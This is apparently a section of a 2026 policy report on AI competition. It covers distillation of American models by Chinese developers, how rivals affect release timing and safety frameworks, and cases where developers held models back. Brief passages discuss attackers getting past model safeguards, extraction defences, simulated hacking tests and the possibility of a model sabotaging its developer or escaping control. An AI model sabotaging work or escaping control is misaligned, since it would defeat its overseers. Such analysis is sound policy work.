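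A teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student model's work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against lists of criteria. A developer can use such grades to guide reinforcement learning.

The word "distillation" originally referred only to a 2015 method in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that its teacher assigns to every possible next fragment of text. Companies that sell access to their models don't show customers enough information to do this. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data. He considers synthetic data arguably the most useful everyday method for improving models.

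The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that how much a student model learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can get and partly on how much compute the developer has for training. A developer with very few chips could therefore do little even with unlimited outputs.

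### Ordinary practice and breach of contract

Most distillation is uncontroversial. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its premium image generator, and OpenAI offers businesses tools for making custom versions of its models. Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones.

The dispute is over whether companies have permission to train competing products on another developer's outputs. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all found Chinese companies doing this. The three companies considered it a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, industrial-scale extraction, which it says fraud typically makes possible.

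The line between the two has not always mattered much. For years, providers have forbidden customers to train competing models on their outputs. Lambert recalls that American academics and builders of open models worried about the ban in 2022 and 2023, but that no provider has taken action against the smaller ones. Anthropic itself faces a similar accusation. Music publishers are suing it, alleging that it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and it argues that this is fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. None of this changes how much a student model learns, but most of the evidence comes from companies that are parties to the dispute.

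### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In February 2026, three American companies published accusations within weeks of each other. Just Security, a law and policy forum, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, and that Google described similar attempts on Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude.

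Anthropic has since published larger numbers. It wrote to two senators about Alibaba in June, and in September it accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the September counts for several of them. All the figures in the table come from Anthropic and are minimums.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | Period | Exchanges (million) |
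|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 |
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 0.15 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 |
| September | Zhipu | June and July | 3.4 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come after 5 June, at a rate of more than two million a day. Either the daily rate of extraction more than tripled that summer, or the June count missed a large part of the extraction. A provider can count only what it detects, so the growth in the table is partly due to increased detection.

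Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, and that in some of the February cases other firms saw the same behaviour on their own platforms. The American government made a similar accusation on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024 (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). The agencies don't sell AI models, but their government is competing with China.

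The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. He said that American companies were trying to kick away the ladder, and that distillation was common across the industry. He questioned Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, but did not dispute Anthropic's counts. Three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies.

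### What distillation is worth in months

Exchange counts measure how much followers took, but not how much it helped them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate the benefit. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the measured one.

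The 13 months match the formula that links lag to compute. If the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed to reach a known capability level to a third each year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leaders' compute would lag by 13.4 months. The lag rises with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so cutting the ratio from 16 to its square root, 4, would halve the lag. IFP's estimate therefore implies that distillation is worth as much to a Chinese developer as four times its compute, which is within the "several-fold" saving that Epoch AI thinks possible.

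IFP set the size of the gain using the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained smaller models on solutions written by R1, and they did better than a model of similar size that had learned by trial and error. But DeepSeek owned R1, could see all its reasoning and could generate as many solutions as it liked. A company distilling a rival's model has none of these advantages, and the model it trains is large and already has many of the rival model's skills. So although the experiments are good evidence that distillation works, they are weak evidence that it produces a gain of 6.5 months between rival companies.

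The result also depends on the ratio of 16. The next table changes only that ratio and keeps IFP's relation between compute and lag. It shows how much help followers would need to end up 6.5 months behind.

| Leaders' compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lag from compute alone (months) | Months that learning from the leader must explain | Equivalent increase in the follower's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
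| 16 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 times |
| 9 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 times |
| 3.5 | 5.9 | None | None |

The ratios of nine and 3.5 come from Parrack, and the ratio of five comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which forecast that China would be three to six months behind. At the lowest ratio, Chinese developers would be about where they are now even without help. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the American lead for models that companies have finished but not yet released. With a lag of 8.5 months, even the 16-fold ratio would leave only 4.5 months to explain. The estimates therefore range from zero to about half a year, mostly because of uncertainty about chips.

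ChinaTalk itself suspects that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months from American progress, because distillation is only one of the ways they learn from it. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and independent work with software tools, even with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It has not expressed the improvement in months. Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate, since it wants tighter chip controls and has asked Congress to penalise the companies involved.

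### Lambert's doubts

Lambert accepts that distillation helps but doubts that it is a crucial factor, and he thinks its effect would be hard to express in months. He estimated that the February exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 text fragments each, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion fragments together. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion in the stage after pretraining, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be quite reasonable. He concluded that the two companies had enough to improve their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter.

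His estimate of DeepSeek's use is out of date, because Anthropic later counted 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. By his method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or a tenth to a quarter of the roughly 15 trillion that leading models used for pretraining in early 2025. Alibaba almost certainly did not train on all of them, since distillation often uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. But the size of the data sets is no longer a good reason to think the effect is small.

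His other objections don't depend on size. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so a company has to do its own research to benefit from them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper that favours government action against the practice, acknowledges the same problem. The best models also now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which they have to learn from their own attempts rather than another model's. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A teacher can set the tasks and grade the results, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek, but the student's developer still has to provide the chips to generate the attempts.

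However, Lambert describes access to a leader's model as a shortcut to more compute. A developer with money but not enough chips can pay for the model's answers instead of generating data itself, and renting a model is much easier than getting tens of thousands of chips. This supports IFP's approach of treating distillation as equivalent to extra compute, though not necessarily its factor of four.

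### Reasoning or data

The effect of hiding the leader's reasoning also depends on what followers copy. It should hurt them badly if they mainly copy that reasoning, and less if they mainly need good training data of any kind, because they can get such data from many models and from people.

Interconnected's blog essay *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that some independent Chinese companies distil because they are short of data. It says large technology companies have data from their other businesses, as Google does from YouTube, and would suffer much less if providers shut off distillation. The essay noted that Anthropic had not caught any large Chinese company distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of the largest, of the biggest campaign it has measured, though Alibaba may have taken data that it could do without. ByteDance fits the argument better. Its founder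 told staff that it would not distil, and it appears on neither Anthropic's list nor the American agencies'.

The disclosures give mixed evidence. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the February exchanges and sought examples of programming and tool use, which are mostly data in this sense. Alibaba, however, wanted Claude's reasoning, according to Anthropic. Anthropic argues that general reasoning improves performance on almost every task. It found that a distilled model can become better at dangerous work in biology or cyberattacks even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. The original model's safeguards don't carry over, so the developer of the distilled model decides how much protection to add.

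ChinaTalk observes that Chinese developers seem to have learned most from American models in software engineering, where they are also closest to them. This fits the idea that distillation works, but developers can also train models to program cheaply without a teacher model, since a computer can check the results.

### Learning without the leader's answers

A follower can learn from the leader in several other ways, and they depend on a released model to different degrees.

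| Channel | What the follower gets | Does the leader have to release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Answers, code and sometimes reasoning | Yes |
| The leader's model as a research assistant | Faster work on its own models | Yes |
| Published methods and results | Ideas, and proof that something is possible | No, an announcement is enough |
| Staff and gossip | Unpublished methods | No |
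| Suppliers of data and practice tasks | The same training material, later and cheaper | No |
| Theft of the parameters | The model itself | No |

Followers can also use a leader's model as a research assistant. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and practice tasks, and to research model design. In Gan's terms, this raises *a*, the follower's own research pace, and the effect doesn't fade as the gap narrows. If the leader stopped developing new models but kept selling its best one, followers could keep using it for research.

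The hardest thing for a leader to keep secret is that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer makes a breakthrough, the others know it can be done and put much more effort into doing it too. Even a leader that publishes only a test score reveals this. Employees who change companies bring more detail, but higher pay at the leading companies tends to draw people to them rather than away. Ideas also flow from followers to leaders, though ChinaTalk notes that American companies have produced far more innovations than Chinese ones.

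Theft of the parameters would matter more than everything else in the table, because the thief would have the leader's level at once and would need chips only to run the model. Restricting access reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Security Management reported that in April Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model it had kept from the public. Such access would let them use the model but would not give them a copy of it.

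### Defences at the end of 2026

American companies have been making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports an early finding by Anthropic that these measures cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent.

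Both figures come from the companies that built the defences. OpenAI's covers only hidden reasoning, not ordinary answers, while Anthropic's covers the amount of data collected. A 90 per cent cut to a campaign as large as Alibaba's would leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three developers collected in the February account. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic says that student models benefit from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and if that is right, a 90 per cent cut may not be enough. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

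Hiding reasoning works best when the final answer reveals little, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is a single number. In programming, the provider has to show the customer the code, and often a record of what the model did to write it, or the product is useless.

Other measures rely on cooperation. According to an account by Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. In a memo the same month, the White House promised to share government information with the companies and help them coordinate. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make such sharing easier because it believes competition law gets in the way.

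Lambert expects limited results from these efforts. He considers it almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their models, and thinks restricting chip sales would achieve far more. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is similarly pessimistic. A company could sell its best models only inside its own products, but Lambert doubts any leading developer would soon give up the wider business.

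The strongest evidence that access matters is that Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, but found its defences too hard to overcome and turned to learning from the older, weaker Opus 4.6.

The new defences may eventually show how much distillation helps Chinese developers. If it saves them half a year and the defences hold, the gap should widen clearly in 2027. If the gap stays at six or seven months, Lambert's view will look more plausible. But Chinese developers are also losing access to rented American chips, so a wider gap would not be conclusive.

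### Can a student pass its teacher?

A model can surpass the one it was distilled from. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of its larger one, Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus. By the same reasoning, he argues, Chinese models that distil American ones could pass them, though he thinks this is unlikely.

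A student model can become more reliable than its teacher if the developer checks the teacher's answers and trains the student only on the correct ones. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem in one of every four attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem, it will solve about 94 per cent of them at least once. A student that learns those solutions well could then solve such problems at the first attempt more often than the teacher does. The method fails on problems the teacher never solves and on questions whose answers are hard to check. Going beyond the teacher's range takes reinforcement learning or new methods.

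Anthropic had both for Sonnet, as well as the chips and staff it had used to build Opus. A Chinese developer in the same position would have to do this part of the work with its own, much smaller supply of compute. Distillation can therefore put a follower in a position to overtake the leader, but whether the follower succeeds depends on its own research.

A follower that surpasses the model it learns from may also still trail the frontier, because it can only query models it can access. In May, Alibaba was allegedly distilling Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since February. Distillation pulls followers towards the level of released models, and how far that level is below the frontier depends on how long the leaders keep their best models to themselves.

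IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if all the leading American developers stopped building new models. The estimate assumes that a follower has a sixteenth of their compute, that distillation is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, and that methods keep improving at the same rate. The follower would catch up after 6.5 months if the leaders kept selling their last models, and after 13 months if they withdrew them. In both cases, it would need 13 months before it could surpass the leaders' level, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

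On these assumptions, distillation lets a follower match the leaders half a year sooner, but it does not make the frontier start rising again any sooner. In practice the frontier would probably start rising somewhat sooner too, because a follower that has caught up can use its own strong model to write training data, grade answers and assist its researchers. The frontier would then start rising again between 6.5 and 13 months after the halt, or later if methods improved more slowly once the leaders had stopped.

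## Whether developers speed up or loosen their rules because of rivals

Distillation and borrowed methods let one developer's progress help another, but competition could also change what developers choose to do. In the race models, companies go faster or take fewer precautions because their rivals do, so one bold company raises the capability level that the others choose. The evidence for this comes mainly from the timing of model releases, how much each new model improved, and what companies wrote about competitors in their safety rules.

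A company can respond to a rival's release by launching a finished model sooner than planned. This raises the released level earlier but does not change the frontier level. The company can also put more people and chips than planned into building a stronger model. That would raise the frontier level, but only months later, when it is hard to tell what caused the change.

### OpenAI's replies to DeepSeek and Google

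DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but R1 does not seem to have changed the date, because OpenAI had announced on 20 December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January.

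R1 led OpenAI to show users more of its models' reasoning. DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning in full, while OpenAI hid most of its own. On the day o3-mini came out, Altman promised users a more detailed view and credited R1 with changing his mind. OpenAI introduced it within a week. Customers and anyone hoping to train another model on the output could see more, but the model was no more capable.

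Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, drew a stronger reaction. In early December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo that told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported that the company moved the launch forward from later in the month because of Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week.

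Simo had an interest in denying that OpenAI had rushed, and The Verge relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI probably did change the release date, but by at most two or three weeks, and it already had the model. The shift in priorities could matter more for the frontier level, since people who stop working on advertising can work on models. However, much of the code red concerned ChatGPT's speed and everyday usefulness, which do little to make the strongest system more capable.

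### Close pairs in 2026

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and two days later OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra. A frontier model takes far longer than two days to build, so in both cases rivalry could have changed only the launch date.

In February, either company may have picked the day to draw attention away from the other, but that would have moved a launch by days at most. OpenAI's own safety checks better explain the timing in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI had slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" danger level in its safety rules. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressures would partly determine how long such efforts lasted.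 Anthropic's launch may therefore have shortened Astra's delay, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Chance alone would produce some close pairs. Suppose that each of the two companies releases eight notable models a year, on random days. The expected number of pairs no more than two days apart is then

8 × 8 × 5/365 ≈ 0.9 a year

Two releases count as close if they come out within two days of each other, which gives a five-day window. The chance of at least one close pair in a year is 58 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 22 per cent. Companies tend to avoid weekend releases, which makes close pairs more likely, and counting other developers raises the chance further. Google and OpenAI had another close pair in November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day after OpenAI's new model.

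| Rival's release | The apparent reply | Changed date? | Changed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | o3-mini, 31 January | No sign of it | Only how much reasoning users saw |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December | Probably, by up to three weeks | Perhaps slightly |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day | By days at most | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | No evidence, and safety checks explain the timing | No |

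None of these releases shows that a rival's boldness led a developer to build a stronger system. Some companies do not try to keep up. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with others taking the lead. Both companies are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit from the race even if they do not lead it.

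### Improvement where a developer lags

Launch dates cover a few cases, but *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) looks for reactions to rivals across many releases. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating similar to a chess player's, with separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

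The data run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover 422 models from 59 organisations. For their main test, Raman and colleagues kept the 12 developers that had replaced their best model at least four times. That gave them 106 replacements in eight categories each, or 848 observations. For each one, they compared the new model's improvement over the old one with the old model's gap to the best rival just before the launch:

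improvement = usual improvement + 0.48 × gap to the best rival

The "usual improvement" allows for what is normal for that developer in that category, and for that category in that quarter. A developer that trailed by 10 more points in a category therefore improved by about 5 more points in it. The uncertainty range is about 0.25 to 0.71 points of improvement per point of gap. Voting noise alone can produce this pattern, because an unluckily low rating makes both the gap and the next improvement look larger. Raman and colleagues estimated that noise would account for only 0.10 to 0.14 points, and they subtracted this.

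This looks like a response to competition, but a gap can be wide because the rival is strong or because the developer's own model is weak. Raman and colleagues separated these two causes in an appendix:

new rating = usual level + 0.36 × old rating − 0.08 × best rival's rating

The data show no sign that a stronger rival leads to a stronger next model. If a developer's old model was equally good in mathematics and coding, and the best rival was 50 points stronger in mathematics, the formula predicts that the developer's next model would be 4 points weaker in mathematics. The uncertainty range runs from 15 points weaker to 7 points stronger. Developers do typically improve where they were weak. When the old model was 50 points weaker in mathematics than in coding, compared with its usual levels, the next model would typically be only 18 points weaker. This improvement looks like a reaction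 to the best rival because the gap to that rival was also wider in mathematics.

Raman and colleagues suggest diminishing returns as an explanation. A developer that is weak in mathematics has easy improvements left to make there, whatever its rivals do. This result is a problem for two of the three positions. If competition pushed developers to build stronger models, or if developers learned a lot from the leader, one would expect a stronger rival to precede a stronger next model.

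However, the test could easily miss either effect. The formula adjusts for the average level in each quarter, so it would miss all developers speeding up together after an impressive release. It also compares a new model with the rival's rating just before launch, long after training ended, so a reaction that took six months would show up weakly or not at all. The ratings don't cover launch dates, spending or safeguards. The study is therefore good evidence against quick reactions within individual categories, but weak evidence against a general speed-up.

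Developers' models moved closer together in score between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the top model and the tenth-best fell by 53 per cent, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Competition could have caused this, but so could the spread of techniques among developers, or a test that doesn't distinguish well between strong models. Raman and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether leaderboards cause the convergence.

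### What the safety rules say about rivals

Several large developers have published rules on what protections they need before they train or release a dangerous model, and some of those rules depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI published the current version in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

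Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and noted that the same revision had made OpenAI's testing for disinformation voluntary. The Decoder pointed out that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company in a hurry would probably shorten its reviews, but OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, which would shorten the reviews anyway.

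Before February 2026, Anthropic could release a model only if it was far from the next danger threshold or already had the protections required at that threshold. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because the extra risk from Anthropic's model would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

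Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause, so Anthropic no longer needs an exception to it. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". As of July 2026, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

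| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
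| A competitor has a better protection | Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider doing so. When it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, it has to publish a comparison with them and explain the benefits of going ahead. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve. GovAI found that the revision did not lower any protection Anthropic already had, but its first reaction was rather negative.

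Google DeepMind and Meta also take other developers into account. In the 2025 editions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it cannot reduce the risk. Under that wording, the commitment does not cover a Meta model if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible.

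### How a low standard could spread

These clauses are about safeguards, but they also affect capability, because a developer that requires fewer safeguards can build or release a given model sooner and so becomes more permissive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra compute needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If that applied to all of a company's research, Gan's exponent of one half implies that research would slow by about a tenth. A developer that dropped such monitoring because of a rival would regain that speed.

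One careless developer is enough to weaken the rules, but strengthening them usually takes every developer. OpenAI may relax its requirements after a single rival's release, while Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if all the relevant ones are careful. Anthropic also promises to delay when it leads, but that promise lapses once the delay erases its lead. OpenAI was only three index points behind in November, so Anthropic would find it hard to show that no competitor was close.

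The effect can add up across companies. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and a determined attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards of each of the four careful developers and a 40 per cent chance with the permissive one. The careful developers then relax their safeguards, one after another, until the attacker's chance with each is 30 per cent. They are still more protective than the permissive developer, as OpenAI's clause requires. If the attacker tries all five systems and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting past at least one developer's safeguards rises from about 51 per cent to about 86 per cent.

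| Careful developers that have relaxed | Chance that the attacker succeeds somewhere | Added by the latest one (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| One | 64.0% | 12.9 |
| Two | 73.5% | 9.5 |
| Three | 80.4% | 7.0 |
| Four | 85.6% | 5.1 |

Each developer that relaxes its rules adds less risk than the one before, so each has a stronger case that its own change makes little difference. Together the four add 34.5 points, slightly more than the 32.6 points that the permissive developer added by entering the market. The last developer to relax would therefore find it easiest to meet a limit on each developer's added risk, when the total danger is already highest.

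### The defence that the second adds little

The companies' defence assumes instead that everybody who wants to misuse AI goes straight to the weakest system. The attacker's chance in the example then stays at 40 per cent however many other developers relax their safeguards. A careful developer that kept its strict safeguards would lose customers, and money for safety research, without preventing any attacks. Anthropic argues more generally that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. The true effect probably lies between the two extremes, because attackers prefer the weakest system but may not all be able to use it, and some will try another if the first fails.

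The defence is much weaker for dangers that come from the AI system itself. If a model might sabotage its developer's work or escape its control, a second such model is a separate source of danger, as in Gan's race model, and the second developer's precautions matter almost as much as the first's. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

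The defence also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the dangers that other systems "unavoidably" pose. But if two developers each justify loosening their rules by pointing to the other, the danger from each is avoidable, because it would disappear if both kept their old rules. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the two from undercutting each other indefinitely, but a careful developer could still loosen its rules most of the way to a careless rival's.

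Critics of Anthropic see its new policy as part of a wider pattern. In October 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode. The complaints included the abandoned unilateral commitments and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing costly choices, including strict filtering of biology questions and the delay of Claude Mythos. These choices show that a company in a close race can keep standards that cost it money, though Amodei chose examples that favour Anthropic.

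In August 2026 Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and within days OpenAI paused some of its work, according to Axios. OpenAI's pause suggests that developers don't quickly and reliably loosen their rules when a rival presses ahead. However, OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, so the clause about rivals may change. Anthropic's February revision is better evidence that rivals matter, because the company gave up a firm promise over what competitors might do.

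## What happened when developers held back

The table lists eight occasions since 2019, six of them in 2026, when developers held models back. The fourth column gives the first model from another developer to come near the same capability level, with the time counted from when the cautious developer had or announced its own.

| Developer and model | What it held back | For how long | First comparable model from elsewhere | Main unknown |
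|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Release of the full model | 38 weeks | A copy by two students, after 27 weeks | Whether earlier release would have led to misuse |
| Anthropic, first Claude (2022) | Release | 10 to 12 months | ChatGPT, after 6 to 9 months | How the two models compared |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Release to the public | 15 weeks | GPT-5.5, after about 8 weeks, on a hacking test | How close they were at other work |
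| Anthropic, unreleased models (summer 2026) | Some training and hacking tests | Several weeks | No withheld model to match | How much research slowed |
| OpenAI, newest models (August 2026) | Some training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks or more | No withheld model to match | Which later model the delay affected |
| OpenAI, most capable models (autumn 2026) | Training, testing and use with software tools | Under eight weeks | Google and Anthropic both led the rankings meanwhile | What the chips did instead |
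| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Release | For good, with a successor after seven weeks | Probably Claude Fable 5.2, within six weeks | How strong it was |
| Anthropic, next model (November 2026) | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Too early to tell | Whether other training filled the gap |

Half of these cases are release delays, which lower the released level but not the frontier level. The other half are pauses in training or testing, and only those could have made the strongest system weaker than it would otherwise have been.

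### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It published a paper about the model but released only a much smaller version, because it worried people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

By then OpenAI was no longer the only developer with a model at that level. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published their own model of the same size, which did about as well on most tests. They estimated that the computing cost around $50,000. In the same month Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large. So OpenAI held the full model back for 38 weeks, but a comparable model was public after 27. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence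 that people were misusing the smaller versions. That doesn't show whether people would have misused the full model if it had been released in February. The case shows that a developer has little control over who gets a capability once it has described its method and others can repeat it cheaply. A frontier model now costs many thousands of times more, so two students could not do the same today.

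Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's choice determined which company released such an assistant first, and delayed the public's access to one by several months at most. It had no visible effect on frontier capability. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, in August 2022, and was also holding it back for further safety work.

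### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected cyber defence partners access to Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April. The public waited 15 weeks for a model of the same class, while Anthropic's own researchers could use Mythos Preview throughout. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), citing a post by Amodei, reports that Anthropic released such a model to everyone only once stronger safeguards against hacking were in place.

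OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. On AISI's simulated company network, where the institute had also tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs. With only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the result is too uncertain to rank the two models. It shows, however, that a second developer had a system able to complete the attack.

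OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to a model announced a couple of weeks earlier. It was already on its way to that level, roughly two months behind Anthropic. Anthropic held back for 15 weeks, but OpenAI's release cut the effect of that delay to about eight, at least for hacking ability, which is what the maximum rule predicts for the released level. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with its own safeguards, so an ordinary customer may not have been able to do what AISI's testers did.

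Anthropic's purpose, though, was to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool, not to lower the frontier. The partners had a head start of nine weeks over Anthropic's customers but little more than two over OpenAI's. How much two weeks helps depends on how quickly the partners can fix what they find, and large organisations often need months.

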